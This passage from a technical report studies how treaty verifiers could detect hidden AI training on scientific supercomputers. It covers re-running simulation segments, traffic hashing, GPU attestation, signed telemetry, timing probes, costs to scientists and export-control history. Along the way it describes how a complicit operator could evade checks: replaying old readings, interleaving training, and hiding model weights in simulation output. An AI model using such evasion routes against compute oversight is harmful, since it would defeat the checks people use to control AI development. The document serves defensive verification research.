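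Re-running a short stretch would show that. The verifier could start from a full-precision restart file, run perhaps 100 steps and compare the resulting positions with those the operator recorded. Rounding differences would still be small after so few steps. As with climate models, the operator must not know in advance which steps the verifier will choose. This check would be the natural equivalent of the nine-step test, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

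### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check shows that the declared program leads from one recorded state to the next, but not that the chips ran no other work. If an operator interleaves training with a complete and honest simulation, every segment is genuine, so f is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many checks the verifier makes.

A spot check also doesn't show when or where the simulation ran. An operator could submit restart files from an old simulation, or from one that ran on undeclared chips, and use the declared chips for training. The verifier could rule out old files by supplying a random number that the program must use to set the atoms' starting velocities. Every later state would then depend on that number, so nobody could have computed those states before the verifier supplied it. To rule out undeclared chips, the verifier would need measurements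 on the declared chips, such as the signature check.

Still, with enough spot checks, an evader can't free much time by inventing results and has to run the real simulation alongside the hidden training. The training must then fit into the time, memory and network capacity that the simulation leaves over, and a verifier can try to measure all three.

### Accounting for the rest of the machine

Re-running a segment also shows how long it should take. Suppose segments took 50 minutes on average according to the operator's records, but 100 randomly chosen segments average 40 minutes when the verifier re-runs them on the same number and type of chips. A fifth of the recorded time is then unexplained. This comparison is more reliable than one based on a general benchmark, because the verifier times the actual simulation at many different stages. Re-execution can also tighten the limit that power-meter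 readings place on hidden work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) similarly argues that if a verifier confirms enough of the declared work of an AI service, the cluster can't have had the time and free capacity for much hidden work. The argument is weaker for simulations limited by memory speed, because training could run at the same time on the arithmetic units they leave idle.

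Cankaya's MIRI paper proposes a more detailed accounting, in which the verifier models how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work uses and compares this with what the chips produced. For a simulation, that output would be completed time steps. The paper mentions only research on this method that others have yet to publish.

Checking memory could be particularly useful because training a large model takes far more of it than many simulations do. Cankaya describes filling memory with random data from the verifier and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had deleted the data to make room for something else could not answer in time, because fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, while reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds.

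Cankaya would mainly use this to wipe a machine between jobs, which takes tens of minutes for its main memory and hours for its disks. Keeping the spare memory full while a simulation ran would constrain hidden training more, but it would also interfere with honest simulations whose memory needs change. The operator would also need software that responded to the verifier's queries without slowing the job.

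### Recording what enters and leaves

Training needs data to come in, and its weights have to get out if anyone is to use them elsewhere. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, whose proposal the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. They would put a device on every connection:

1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen connection numbers, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
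2. It calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A glass splitter copies this stream of hashes to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
4. The operator stores the original traffic. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to show the matching data to a secure checking facility.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can check what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that storing a year's traffic for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving chatbots would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

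On a scientific machine, incoming traffic might be more revealing than outgoing traffic. A checking facility that opened a random sample of a protein project's incoming data should notice terabytes of training text. An operator might have brought the text in before the recording began, so the verifier would also have to inspect the data already in storage.

Outgoing traffic is harder to check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues found that AI services could hide information in the small differences between an original answer and a re-run. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a terabyte this way in under three days. Simulations that don't repeat exactly have a similar weakness, and their output is large. If a verifier could not confirm an eighth of the bits in a simulation's results, 1.1 terabytes of results could hide a 70-billion-weight model in 16-bit format, which takes up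 140 gigabytes. Making the programs exactly repeatable would close this gap, and rounding the results before they leave the building would narrow it.

The recording does not stop anyone from training a model and using it inside the same facility. It also fails if someone can carry a disk out, so guards or cameras have to watch the building. Remote access is a further problem at a research centre, where hundreds of scientists log in from elsewhere and type commands. Cankaya lists as an open question whether an operator could explain all its outgoing traffic even on AI servers, where the traffic is probably more uniform.

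Taps inside the cluster could record the exchange of gradients directly, but the networks there carry so much data that Cankaya expects the taps to record only random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple light splitters work at such high data rates.

### How close the two proposals are to use

Neither system exists yet. Cankaya calls the MIRI paper a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. The paper leaves basic questions open, including how to install the equipment securely and what should happen after a mismatch. The Oxford proposal covers less and specifies its device in more detail, but Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe it as conceptual and say it still needs testing. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

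| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Device that hashes outside traffic | Detailed design and a slow software simulation; stock exchanges already use similar recording equipment |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Demonstrated on a reprogrammed network switch; no version hardened against a hostile state |
| Secure facility for re-running work | Design only; arms-control researchers have built simpler systems for checking warheads |
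| Memory challenges | Early experiments; not yet shown to tell one server's memory from another's over a network |
| Accounting for chip use | Research under way but unpublished |
| Taps inside the cluster | Feasibility studies |

Both proposals also concentrate on AI inference, where a typical unit of work is one request and its answer. A version for science would use simulation segments instead, and would need a comparison method for each major program that doesn't reproduce its results exactly. A research centre could try the simplest part now, without new hardware, by hashing restart files as jobs write them and re-running a few segments of programs that do.

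## Attesting the code that ran

A spot check can show that a simulation's results are genuine, but not that the chips ran nothing else. Attestation could close part of that gap. The hardware signs a record of the software a machine has loaded, and the verifier compares that record with a list of known programs. If a machine could run only a known simulation program, the verifier would rely much less on power readings to infer whether the machine had also trained a model.

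Attestation already comes with confidential computing, which runs a customer's software in protected memory that the machine's owner cannot read. Customers use attestation to check what a cloud company's machine is running before they send it secret data. A verifier could use the same evidence to check the cloud company or the customer.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia publishes few of the details, so they intercepted messages between the chip and its driver, the software through which a computer controls a device. The process has six steps:

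1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the signature on the first piece of firmware (the chip's own control software) before running it. Later pieces go through similar checks. The chip also computes a hash of each piece, called a measurement.
3. The chip combines its secret with some of these measurements to make a second key, the attestation key.
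4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip returns a report with that number and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. The random number proves that the report is new.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and compares them with the records.

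This covers only the GPU. The main processor has to do the same for the rest of the machine. Intel's version, TDX, runs the customer's operating system and programs inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, one register on the processor records the virtual machine's firmware and initial set-up. Others record the core of the operating system, its start-up options and its initial disk.

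A register has room for only one hash, so each new measurement m changes its value from R to

R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so software that loads later can't erase an earlier entry. Intel's system then signs the values for a remote verifier. Intel and Nvidia each run a service that checks their own half of the evidence.

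### Which layers the hardware measures

| Layer | Does attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
| GPU settings and firmware | Yes, in the GPU's signed report |
| Virtual machine's firmware and operating-system core | Yes, in Intel's signed report |
| GPU driver | Only through the virtual machine's own checks |
| Simulation program | Only if a measured layer below records it or checks its signature |
| Input files and scripts | Not by default |
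| GPU code generated during the run | No |

A user on Nvidia's developer forum found the gap in the third row by accident, when a GPU still passed attestation after the user loaded a modified driver (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, including firmware the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* therefore recommends a start-up setting that allows only signed drivers to load.

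The GPU's measurements don't cover the simulation program. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a GPU attestation result can contain, including the chip model, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off and whether the measurements match. None of the listed fields identifies the application or records how much computing the chip has done.

Attestation can also fail on a GPU that nobody has tampered with. Some H100-generation GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. Nvidia warns that older drivers do not recognise this repair, so attestation reports a mismatch. A verifier should expect some of these failures on a machine with thousands of GPUs.

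### What a match proves about a simulation

Suppose a centre starts a virtual machine in which only GROMACS can use the GPU, a fixed policy stops anyone from starting another program, and all the measurements match. This would be strong evidence against interleaving, because Nvidia's system gives each GPU to a single virtual machine, and this one contains nothing that could train a large model.

The verifier learns much less about the simulation from the match. GROMACS might have simulated the declared protein or a different one, or stopped after a minute because of a mistake in an input file. To find out, the verifier would still need the restart files and a spot check.

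If the virtual machine contains Python and PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, the same software could run a molecular simulation or train a language model. The measurements would match in both cases, so attestation would be almost useless for telling them apart.

VASP, an electronic-structure program common on Perlmutter, falls between these cases. A setting in its input file makes it train a force field while it simulates. The measurements are the same with or without that setting, but VASP cannot train a language model. A verifier should therefore sort programs by the largest training run they could carry out, rather than by whether they contain any machine learning.

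The verifier could also tie a run to its inputs. Before reading its input files, a measured program could add a hash of them to the processor's registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, TDX also has a 48-byte field for details of the workload. The hashes in its registers are the same length, so the field could hold a hash of the scientist's declaration. This would stop anyone from changing the inputs or the declaration afterwards, but someone would still have to read the inputs to know what they made the program do.

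An attestation report covers only the software the machine had loaded when it made the report. The operator could later restart the machine with other software, so the verifier would have to request new reports at unannounced times throughout a long run.

Confidential computing also makes it harder for an honest centre to catch a tenant who is hiding training, because protected memory prevents staff from inspecting a running job, which they could normally do. The centre should therefore allow only approved software to run in this mode.

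### Why scientific programs are hard to recognise

Attestation works well for Nvidia's firmware because Nvidia builds every copy. It generates the reference values when it builds each version, and verifiers download them from one place. Nobody appears to keep a similar list of reference values for scientific programs, and compiling one would be difficult.

Scientists and centres often compile these programs themselves, to suit the processor and libraries of a particular machine. Changing the compiler or one option usually changes the finished program, and any change to the program gives a different hash. LAMMPS has dozens of optional packages, and just 20 that a user could include or leave out would allow about a million different builds. Research groups also edit the code, sometimes every week, because a new method often needs a new version of the program.

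Many programs also take instructions from a script. A LAMMPS input script can contain loops and call Python code. For a simulation written in Python, a hash of the Python interpreter shows only that the machine could run Python programs. The verifier would also have to measure every script and judge what it did.

Some GPU code doesn't exist until the simulation starts. OpenMM, another molecular dynamics program, lets a scientist enter a formula for a force and turns it into GPU code during the run. JAX, the library behind one of the weather methods described earlier, compiles whole programs this way. A launch-time measurement covers the compiler but not the code it produces. A modified version of the software could save and hash each piece of generated code, but the verifier would then have to examine many unfamiliar pieces.

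Simulation packages increasingly contain machine learning for good reasons. Recent versions of GROMACS can use PyTorch to calculate forces with a neural network, and LAMMPS has several packages for learned force fields. The verifier could approve such a build only after checking whether users can reach the library's training functions. The file that describes the neural network is also an input, and it specifies which operations the library performs.

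### Signed containers, reproducible builds and short lists

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. A centre could build a container for each approved program and sign it. In the system Nvidia describes, the protected virtual machine itself fetches the container, checks its signature and enforces a fixed policy on which commands the machine's owner can give. Because one signature covers all the libraries, the verifier doesn't need a separate hash for each.

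Nvidia's documentation also lists what the container does not protect. Settings that arrive from outside at start-up remain untrusted unless the customer seals them first, and the machine's owner can tamper with attached storage. Scientific inputs usually arrive through attached storage, so the verifier needs hashes of the inputs as well as a signed container. The signature can be trusted only if the signer can, so if the centre is complicit, the verifier has to sign the container.

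Reproducible builds would help the verifier decide what to sign. In a reproducible build, the same source code, compiler and options always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. A centre could send the verifier its source code and build instructions, and the verifier could repeat the build and see whether the hash matched. The verifier could check each build when somebody wanted to use it, instead of listing a million builds in advance. Package managers such as Guix aim for reproducible builds, but many programs still include the build time or a local folder name, which changes the hash. Someone also has to review the source code, which could be manageable if a research group has changed 200 lines of a program that the verifier already knows.

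The verifier could limit itself to the most-used programs, since Copos and Peisert estimate that a few dozen account for most of the computing at a research centre. Even these could have hundreds of builds, and the remaining computing is too large to ignore, because a tenth of Frontier's time for a year would be enough to exceed the EU's threshold.

A short list therefore can't rule out hidden training on the whole machine. It could still save a lot of effort if centres offered narrow builds of popular programs, without scripting or machine-learning parts that a job doesn't need. The verifier could then spot-check jobs that used these builds less often and examine everything else more closely.

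### Readings that the operator cannot forge

Attestation could also protect the telemetry that classifiers use. These readings normally reach the monitor through the GPU driver, and an operator who controls the driver can replace them with false ones. If the operator sent last week's readings from a climate model, even an accurate classifier would not detect the training.

Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for preventing this:

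- **A protected read path.** The monitor has to get the readings from a place that the operator's software cannot alter.
- **Signed readings.** A key in the hardware signs them on their way to the verifier, along with a fresh random number, so that nobody can substitute old readings from innocent work.
- **Secure start-up of the monitor.** The verifier has to confirm that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved ones. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

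Confidential computing already provides some of what is needed. A monitor inside an attested virtual machine, with a signed driver, might meet the third requirement and partly meet the others, but nobody seems to have tested this. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands between driver and chip but leaves most of their metadata exposed. This could matter because someone who controlled the host computer could reorder, repeat or drop commands, perhaps including requests for readings.

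Protected mode also hides some information a monitor might want. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested it on eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in this mode and restricts precise timers, because both could leak a customer's secrets. Power and utilisation readings remained available, but a chip left in a bad state by earlier work could show 100% utilisation and extra power draw until someone restarted the machine.

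A signature is also no help if the operator can extract the key. Nvidia treats most physical attacks as outside the system's protection and advises customers to use physically secure data centres. That advice makes sense against hackers, but a complicit operator runs the data centre and has physical access to the machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) cites TEE.fail, a low-cost attack on confidential computing that uses a device on the computer's memory connection. Off-chip sensors don't depend on keys inside the operator's machine.

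### Probing a machine that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues asked what a verifier could learn without trusting the GPU or the computer around it. Their method is to give the GPU extra work and time the reply. The extra work should take longer if the chip is busy with something else.

They built four probes and ran them alongside language models doing inference:

| Probe | Work the GPU has to do | Average time on a free chip | Average time beside a language model |
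|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle (on a T4) | Try random inputs until one gives a hash below a target | 19.0 s | 33.3–51.6 s |
| Delay puzzle (T4) | Square very large numbers in a sequence that allows no shortcuts | 5.1 s | 6.0–9.3 s |
| Matrix puzzle (H100) | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | 2.3 s | 3.0–4.7 s |
| Memory test (H100) | Hash 60 gigabytes of random data stored on the GPU | Under half a second | Much longer if some data no longer fits |

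The search puzzle is the least precise because it depends on luck. Its solving times follow an exponential distribution, so an idle T4 that averages 19 seconds would still take more than 33 seconds about one time in six. The verifier would need many puzzles to notice a small model. The delay puzzle is much steadier, but a language model using 12 gigabytes of memory slowed it less than one using 2 gigabytes. The slowdown evidently depends on which parts of the chip the other program uses, as well as on its size.

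The memory test resembles Cankaya's memory challenges but runs on the GPU. The verifier asks for a hash of the test data at an unpredictable moment in each two-minute period. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the reply arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. In one trial, a 48-gigabyte language model and the 60 gigabytes of test data could not fit together on a 96-gigabyte H100, and the delay was clear.

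The first three probes ran continuously, so they used extra power. Monfared and colleagues name two puzzles in their speed results, and both noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test barely affected speed or power, but it took up most of the memory.

Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm, give no error rates, and did not test training or simulations. A genuine simulation would slow the puzzles too, so a delay would show only that the chip was busy. The matrix puzzle might be more informative if the declared simulation hardly used the matrix units, but competition for memory between the two programs could also slow it down.

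The memory test looks more useful for simulations that need little memory. With 60 gigabytes of test data on each 96-gigabyte chip, training a model with 70 billion weights would need at least 32 chips instead of 12, before counting intermediate results. With 90 gigabytes of test data, it would need at least 187. Filling memory this way would make hidden training on a large machine harder, but not impossible.

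The test also has to reach the right chip. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the GPU that responded, but these reveal only the GPU model. On a supercomputer with thousands of identical GPUs, a spare could respond in place of the one being tested. The verifier could make this harder by testing every declared chip at once, but an undeclared chip of the same model might still respond in place of a declared one.

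### What exists in late 2026

GPU attestation is commercially available. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its confidential-container system to May 2026. The system supports the H100, H200, B200 and one workstation-class chip, and Nvidia designed it mainly for running finished AI models.

Existing research machines are poorly suited to it. Frontier has AMD GPUs, Aurora has Intel ones, and Perlmutter's A100s are older than Nvidia's confidential mode. The supported set-ups cover the GPUs in one computer, but a large simulation may use thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between computers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Even within one computer, encrypting the traffic between eight GPUs slowed training by 10% to 13%.

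The functions that would help a verifier most are still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would count their own activity and sign the total. The count would survive a restart and could only go up. The paper also suggests that secure hardware could classify work as AI or non-AI, or limit how many chips can connect to one another.

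| Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed report on GPU firmware | On sale |
| Protected virtual machine with signed containers | On sale for a few Nvidia GPUs |
| Approved list of scientific programs | No known example |
| Telemetry that a hostile operator cannot forge | Proposed |
| Signed count of a chip's operations | Proposed |
| Timing and memory probes | Laboratory tests with language models |

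If the chip kept a separate total for each numeric format, a signed count could clear simulations that run 64-bit arithmetic natively, but not those that emulate it. The count would cover only the chips that reported. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how to combine signed readings from many GPUs into a reliable account of one job.

They expect that changes to AI chip design could take several years to reach production, while manufacturers keep selling chips without these functions. They therefore favour methods that could work on existing chips through new firmware or drivers. The secure parts of today's chips may not be strong enough for that, because their makers did not design them to withstand an owner with unsupervised physical access.

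## What the checks cost genuine scientists

The argument that science gives cover for training assumes that a verifier will tolerate suspicious signals to spare honest scientists. How much it has to tolerate depends on how many honest jobs it would disturb by following up every alarm, and on how much each follow-up would burden the scientists. A verifier can greatly reduce the number of follow-ups, but it will find it harder to reduce what some of them would require scientists to disclose.

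### How many honest jobs a verifier would disturb

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags roughly 3% of honest jobs. At that rate, a machine the size of Frontier running 1,000 honest jobs a day would produce 30 false alarms a day, or nearly 11,000 a year. A single hidden training run would be one alarm among thousands. If each alarm took four staff hours, the centre would need 15 people to follow up full-time, and they would probably stop looking closely after a few weeks of innocent explanations.

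Most of those jobs are too small to matter. Monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^22 training operations, which would take about 4,500 Frontier node-hours at 40% of peak. The whole machine provides about 225,000 node-hours a day, so it can complete at most 50 jobs of that size a day. An evader could split a run into smaller jobs, but the verifier could add up each project's time and run the classifier whenever the total grows by another 4,500 node-hours. The verifier would still make at most 50 checks a day, with 1.5 false alarms.

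The verifier could also contact the scientist only if a second test also flags the work. The run-time check, which compares the declared steps with the machine time they should need, is a good candidate because software can do it automatically. Nobody has measured its error rates, but suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest work and catches 95% of hidden training. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, both tests would flag only 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15% of honest work.

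| What triggers a follow-up | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, on all 1,000 jobs | 30 | 10,950 | 99% |
| Classifier, on at most 50 large jobs | 1.5 | 548 | 99% |
| Classifier and run-time check, independent errors | 0.075 | 27 | 94% |
| The same, if half of the classifier's false alarms also fail the run-time check | 0.75 | 274 | 94% |
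| The same, if all of them do | 1.5 | 548 | 94% |

If the tests' errors are independent, the centre would have about one false alarm every two weeks. But an evader would have to get past only one of the tests, so the chance of missing a hidden run would rise from about 1% to 6%.

The cases in the last two rows are a serious possibility. A new program that emulates 64-bit arithmetic on the chip's matrix units might look like training to the classifier, and might also run for longer than expected because nobody has benchmarked it. If every honest job that the classifier flags also fails the run-time check, adding that check spares no genuine scientists and still misses some training. The verifier should therefore measure how often honest jobs fail both checks before multiplying the two rates.

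Shared errors would also affect the same research groups repeatedly. The centre could clear a program after investigating it once, but an evader could then disguise training as that program. Clearing only one version, at one problem size and for a few months, would make this harder.

The false-alarm rate for scientific jobs could be much higher than 3%. At 25%, the highest rate compatible with Rahman and Tajdari's results, the classifier would raise 12.5 false alarms a day on 50 large jobs. An independent run-time check would reduce that to about four a week. A verifier that checks only large projects can therefore investigate most suspicious signals, as long as each investigation is not too burdensome.

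### What each check asks of scientists

There appear to be no published figures for what these checks would cost a research centre. The table gives rough estimates.

| Check | Staff time | Machine time | Delay | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller declaration | Minutes per job | None | None | Program, problem size, numeric format, length of run |
| Signature recording | About 1.5 inspector-days per configuration | Little, if the recorded run is real work | Until an inspector can attend | Program, inputs and electrical readings |
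| Re-running segments | Little, unless a result doesn't match | About 0.4% to 4% of the machine | Usually none | Program, inputs and intermediate results |
| Attestation | Hours or days per new build | Possibly 10% or more | Until someone approves the build | Source code and scripts |

The declaration is cheap because a script could read most of the answers from the simulation's input file.

If recording each configuration takes three half-day sessions, one inspector would need about two and a half years to record five configurations for each of INCITE's 75 projects, or about six months to record one per project.

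Re-running takes more computing time when a simulation saves its state less often. A 95% chance of finding a false share of 1% requires 299 checks. With 1,000 node-hours between restart files, these checks use about 300,000 node-hours, less than a typical INCITE award. With 10,000 node-hours between files, they use about 3 million, more than INCITE expects to give most projects on one machine. Saving more often reduces the computing time for each check but takes up storage. Three restart files from the kilometre-scale climate model would exceed OLCF's limit on a project's shared temporary files.

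Attestation could take up the most machine time. If encryption slowed simulations by 10%, about as much as it slowed AI training in Asad and Grunseid's tests, a machine of Frontier's size would lose about 8 million node-hours a year, nearly seven times the HIV project's award. Scientists might mind waiting for approval more than losing machine time, especially in groups that edit their code every week.

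### Unpublished, commercial and secret work

A restart file can contain a scientist's unpublished results. The scientist could send the verifier a hash of the file immediately and share the file itself after publication, but the verifier might then discover hidden training months after the AI model was finished. Re-running the segment in a secure facility that reports only whether the results match would be faster and reveal less.

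Industrial users have similar worries about a new drug or the shape of an engine part. A company could declare that it is simulating a million atoms without naming the molecule, but re-running the simulation would still require the full inputs. Heim and colleagues expect oversight of cloud computing to affect few customers, because it would target workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Stricter rules would cover much cheaper workloads. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^22 training operations cost about $5,400, which many ordinary industrial users could afford.

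Defence laboratories would refuse most of these checks. A government that simulates nuclear weapons will not hand restart files to foreign inspectors. Exempting these laboratories' computers would leave a large gap in a strict treaty, since a machine the size of Frontier could perform 10^24 training operations in about two days. Baker and colleagues suggest moving simulations to other kinds of chip, which makes most sense here because inspectors could check the hardware without learning what it calculates. The move would be expensive, and some weapons simulations might run much more slowly.

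### Limits on communication between chips

A rule could also make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not need to look at the work. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes doing this by limiting how much data passes between groups of chips. Each group, or pod, would contain 72 GPUs and could send and receive only 1 gigabit a second, about 14 megabits per GPU. A router would send each incoming request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily be used together.

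The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as long on the same number of GPUs. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has tested the design. Goodman, Levin and colleagues considered the same basic idea in *High-Performance Computing* (1994), where circuit boards would have no working links to other boards, so that each could do only a modest amount of parallel work.

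Large simulations depend on the same links. On 2,048 chips, the kilometre-scale climate model would span about 28 pods, each holding about 12 million columns of air, about 14,000 of them along its edge. If the model has 90 vertical levels and sends ten four-byte numbers for each edge cell, one exchange would be about 50 megabytes and take 0.4 seconds at the limit. A whole time step now takes 0.3 seconds. With five such exchanges per step, the 13-month simulation would take about 80 days instead of 12.

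Fourier transforms would slow down far more, because nearly all the data has to move between pods. In a turbulence simulation with 4,096 points in each direction, a single variable stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 275 gigabytes. Redistributing it once across the same 28 pods would take about 75 seconds, but could take about 5 milliseconds on a network that gives each chip 200 gigabits a second.

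The random router would make either simulation almost impossible, because each region must exchange data with particular other regions. Lucid Computing would in any case allow pods to run only inference, so a research centre would need an exemption. The bandwidth limit alone would hardly affect simulations that fit on 72 GPUs, or large collections of small, independent ones.

A communication limit would also do little against the smaller training runs that strict treaties cover. By the company's figures, one pod can perform about 2.9 × 10^17 training operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 operations in 40 days without any outside traffic. Rahman's modelled sites had less than half as much bandwidth per chip, yet seven of them together kept about 60% of a single cluster's efficiency. On a research machine, the limit could therefore severely hamper the largest simulations and still allow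 banned training.

### Supercomputers sold under safeguards

Export controls provide the closest precedent for such checks. In the 1980s India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, and US officials worried that India might use them to design nuclear weapons. The two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, observers believed that by December 1986 the United States had stopped insisting on American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered violations of its sovereignty.

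In October 1987 the United States and India agreed on a $20 million sale. India had asked for a two-processor Cray but got a single-processor model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the smaller model met the country's needs.

Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray* that the machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994. The public record does not show everything the Americans monitored, but the safeguards restricted who could use the machine and for what. In 1992 the Times of India reported that engineers who needed urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles had failed to get access. The journalist Stuart Auerbach described this in a 1993 article, reposted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a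 Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray's officials cited the incident as evidence that the safeguards worked, though they had a commercial interest in saying so.

The next sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years disputing how to safeguard it, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had developed its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use in its nuclear programme without restrictions. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, told Auerbach that this showed the US had been right to make the purchase difficult. A Cray official said that Washington had created a competitor. An American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

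The restrictions could be hard on honest users. When the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray for weather forecasting, the US government required cameras around the clock and allowed only a few officers with security clearance to use it. A senior forecasting scientist at the observatory told Tech Monitor that he could see the machine but not touch it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, later used standard conditions for buyers in countries of concern. According to BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer has to approve every user, inspect programs as necessary, keep logs for two years and accept inspections at short notice. Remote use needs permission. Universities and research institutions face closer scrutiny than most commercial users, who only have to certify that they will obey the rules, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing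 Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. As of August 2026, BIS still required safeguard plans for exports to certain countries.

Enforcement was much weaker than these conditions suggest. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that official visits confirmed a computer's location but not its use. Energy Department laboratory officials told the auditors that concealing a computer's use was easy. Experts could have examined its internal data, but that would have been costly and intrusive. Commerce Department officials said they no longer reviewed logs and had made no short-notice visits. A later report in GAO's *Export Controls* series found that the department had completed only 104 of 390 required checks on computers exported in fiscal year 1998. All 104 were favourable, but an unfinished check found that two other computers might have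 gone to a military user.

Access controls thus seem to have worked on one closely guarded machine with a narrow purpose. A shared research machine is harder to protect. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, when Cray wanted to sell a supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, a US official considered safeguards impossible with so many users. Secret sites were even harder to protect. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that US experts rejected a sale to an Israeli military site in 1995, but that officials approved it after the government raised its performance threshold.

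### A graduated scheme

The export rules also suggest putting little effort into small cases. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls set too low become ineffective, lose credibility and burden industry for no good reason, although GAO criticised the evidence behind their proposed limits. For training, a verifier could match its checks to the largest run that would fit in a project's total computing time. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the levels on Frontier might be:

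| Project's total node-hours | Training that would fit | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,500 | Under 10^22 operations | Existing job logs; a closer look at 3% of projects, chosen at random |
| 4,500 to 45,000 | 10^22 to 10^23 | Fuller declaration, classifier and run-time check |
| 45,000 to 450,000 | 10^23 to 10^24 | The above, plus hashes of restart files and a few re-runs |
| Over 450,000 | Over 10^24 | The above, plus a witnessed signature recording and inspection of stored data |

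Frontier has room for only about 180 projects a year in the bottom row. If a ban started at 10^26 operations, the verifier could multiply all these limits by 100, and only the largest awards would need more than job logs and occasional random checks.

After an alarm, the centre should usually let the job continue while staff ask questions. If an evader used the whole HIV award to train on 1,000 nodes, it would complete only another 6% of the run during a three-day review. If a job filled the whole machine, staff would need an answer within hours.

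Centres with a good record could also face fewer re-runs. Goodman and colleagues pointed out in a 1994 paper that complete control gives the other side no chance to show good faith.

Scientists could fairly object that the scheme is hardest on new methods. A group that has just invented a method lacks the benchmarks, earlier recordings and perhaps approved build that a group with an established program has, so its jobs would probably raise more alarms and take longer to clear. Some scientists might choose familiar methods just to avoid questions, a loss that wouldn't be counted as a false alarm. The verifier could reduce the problem, though not remove it, by paying for benchmarks of new programs and setting a deadline for each review.

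Verifiers would worry about the small projects they barely check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the American export control system ineffective because countries could link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful one. Similarly, if small projects together used a tenth of Frontier, a year of their computing time would be enough for 18 times the draft treaty's limit on new training.

To reach 10^24 operations this way, an evader would need about 100 projects of 4,500 node-hours each. If the verifier examined a random 3% of small projects, it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the evader's, and 97% of honest small projects would need no closer look. This works only if the list of projects is genuine and the examination reliably detects training. A complicit centre could falsify the list, so the verifier would have to compare it with its own measurements of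 the chips.
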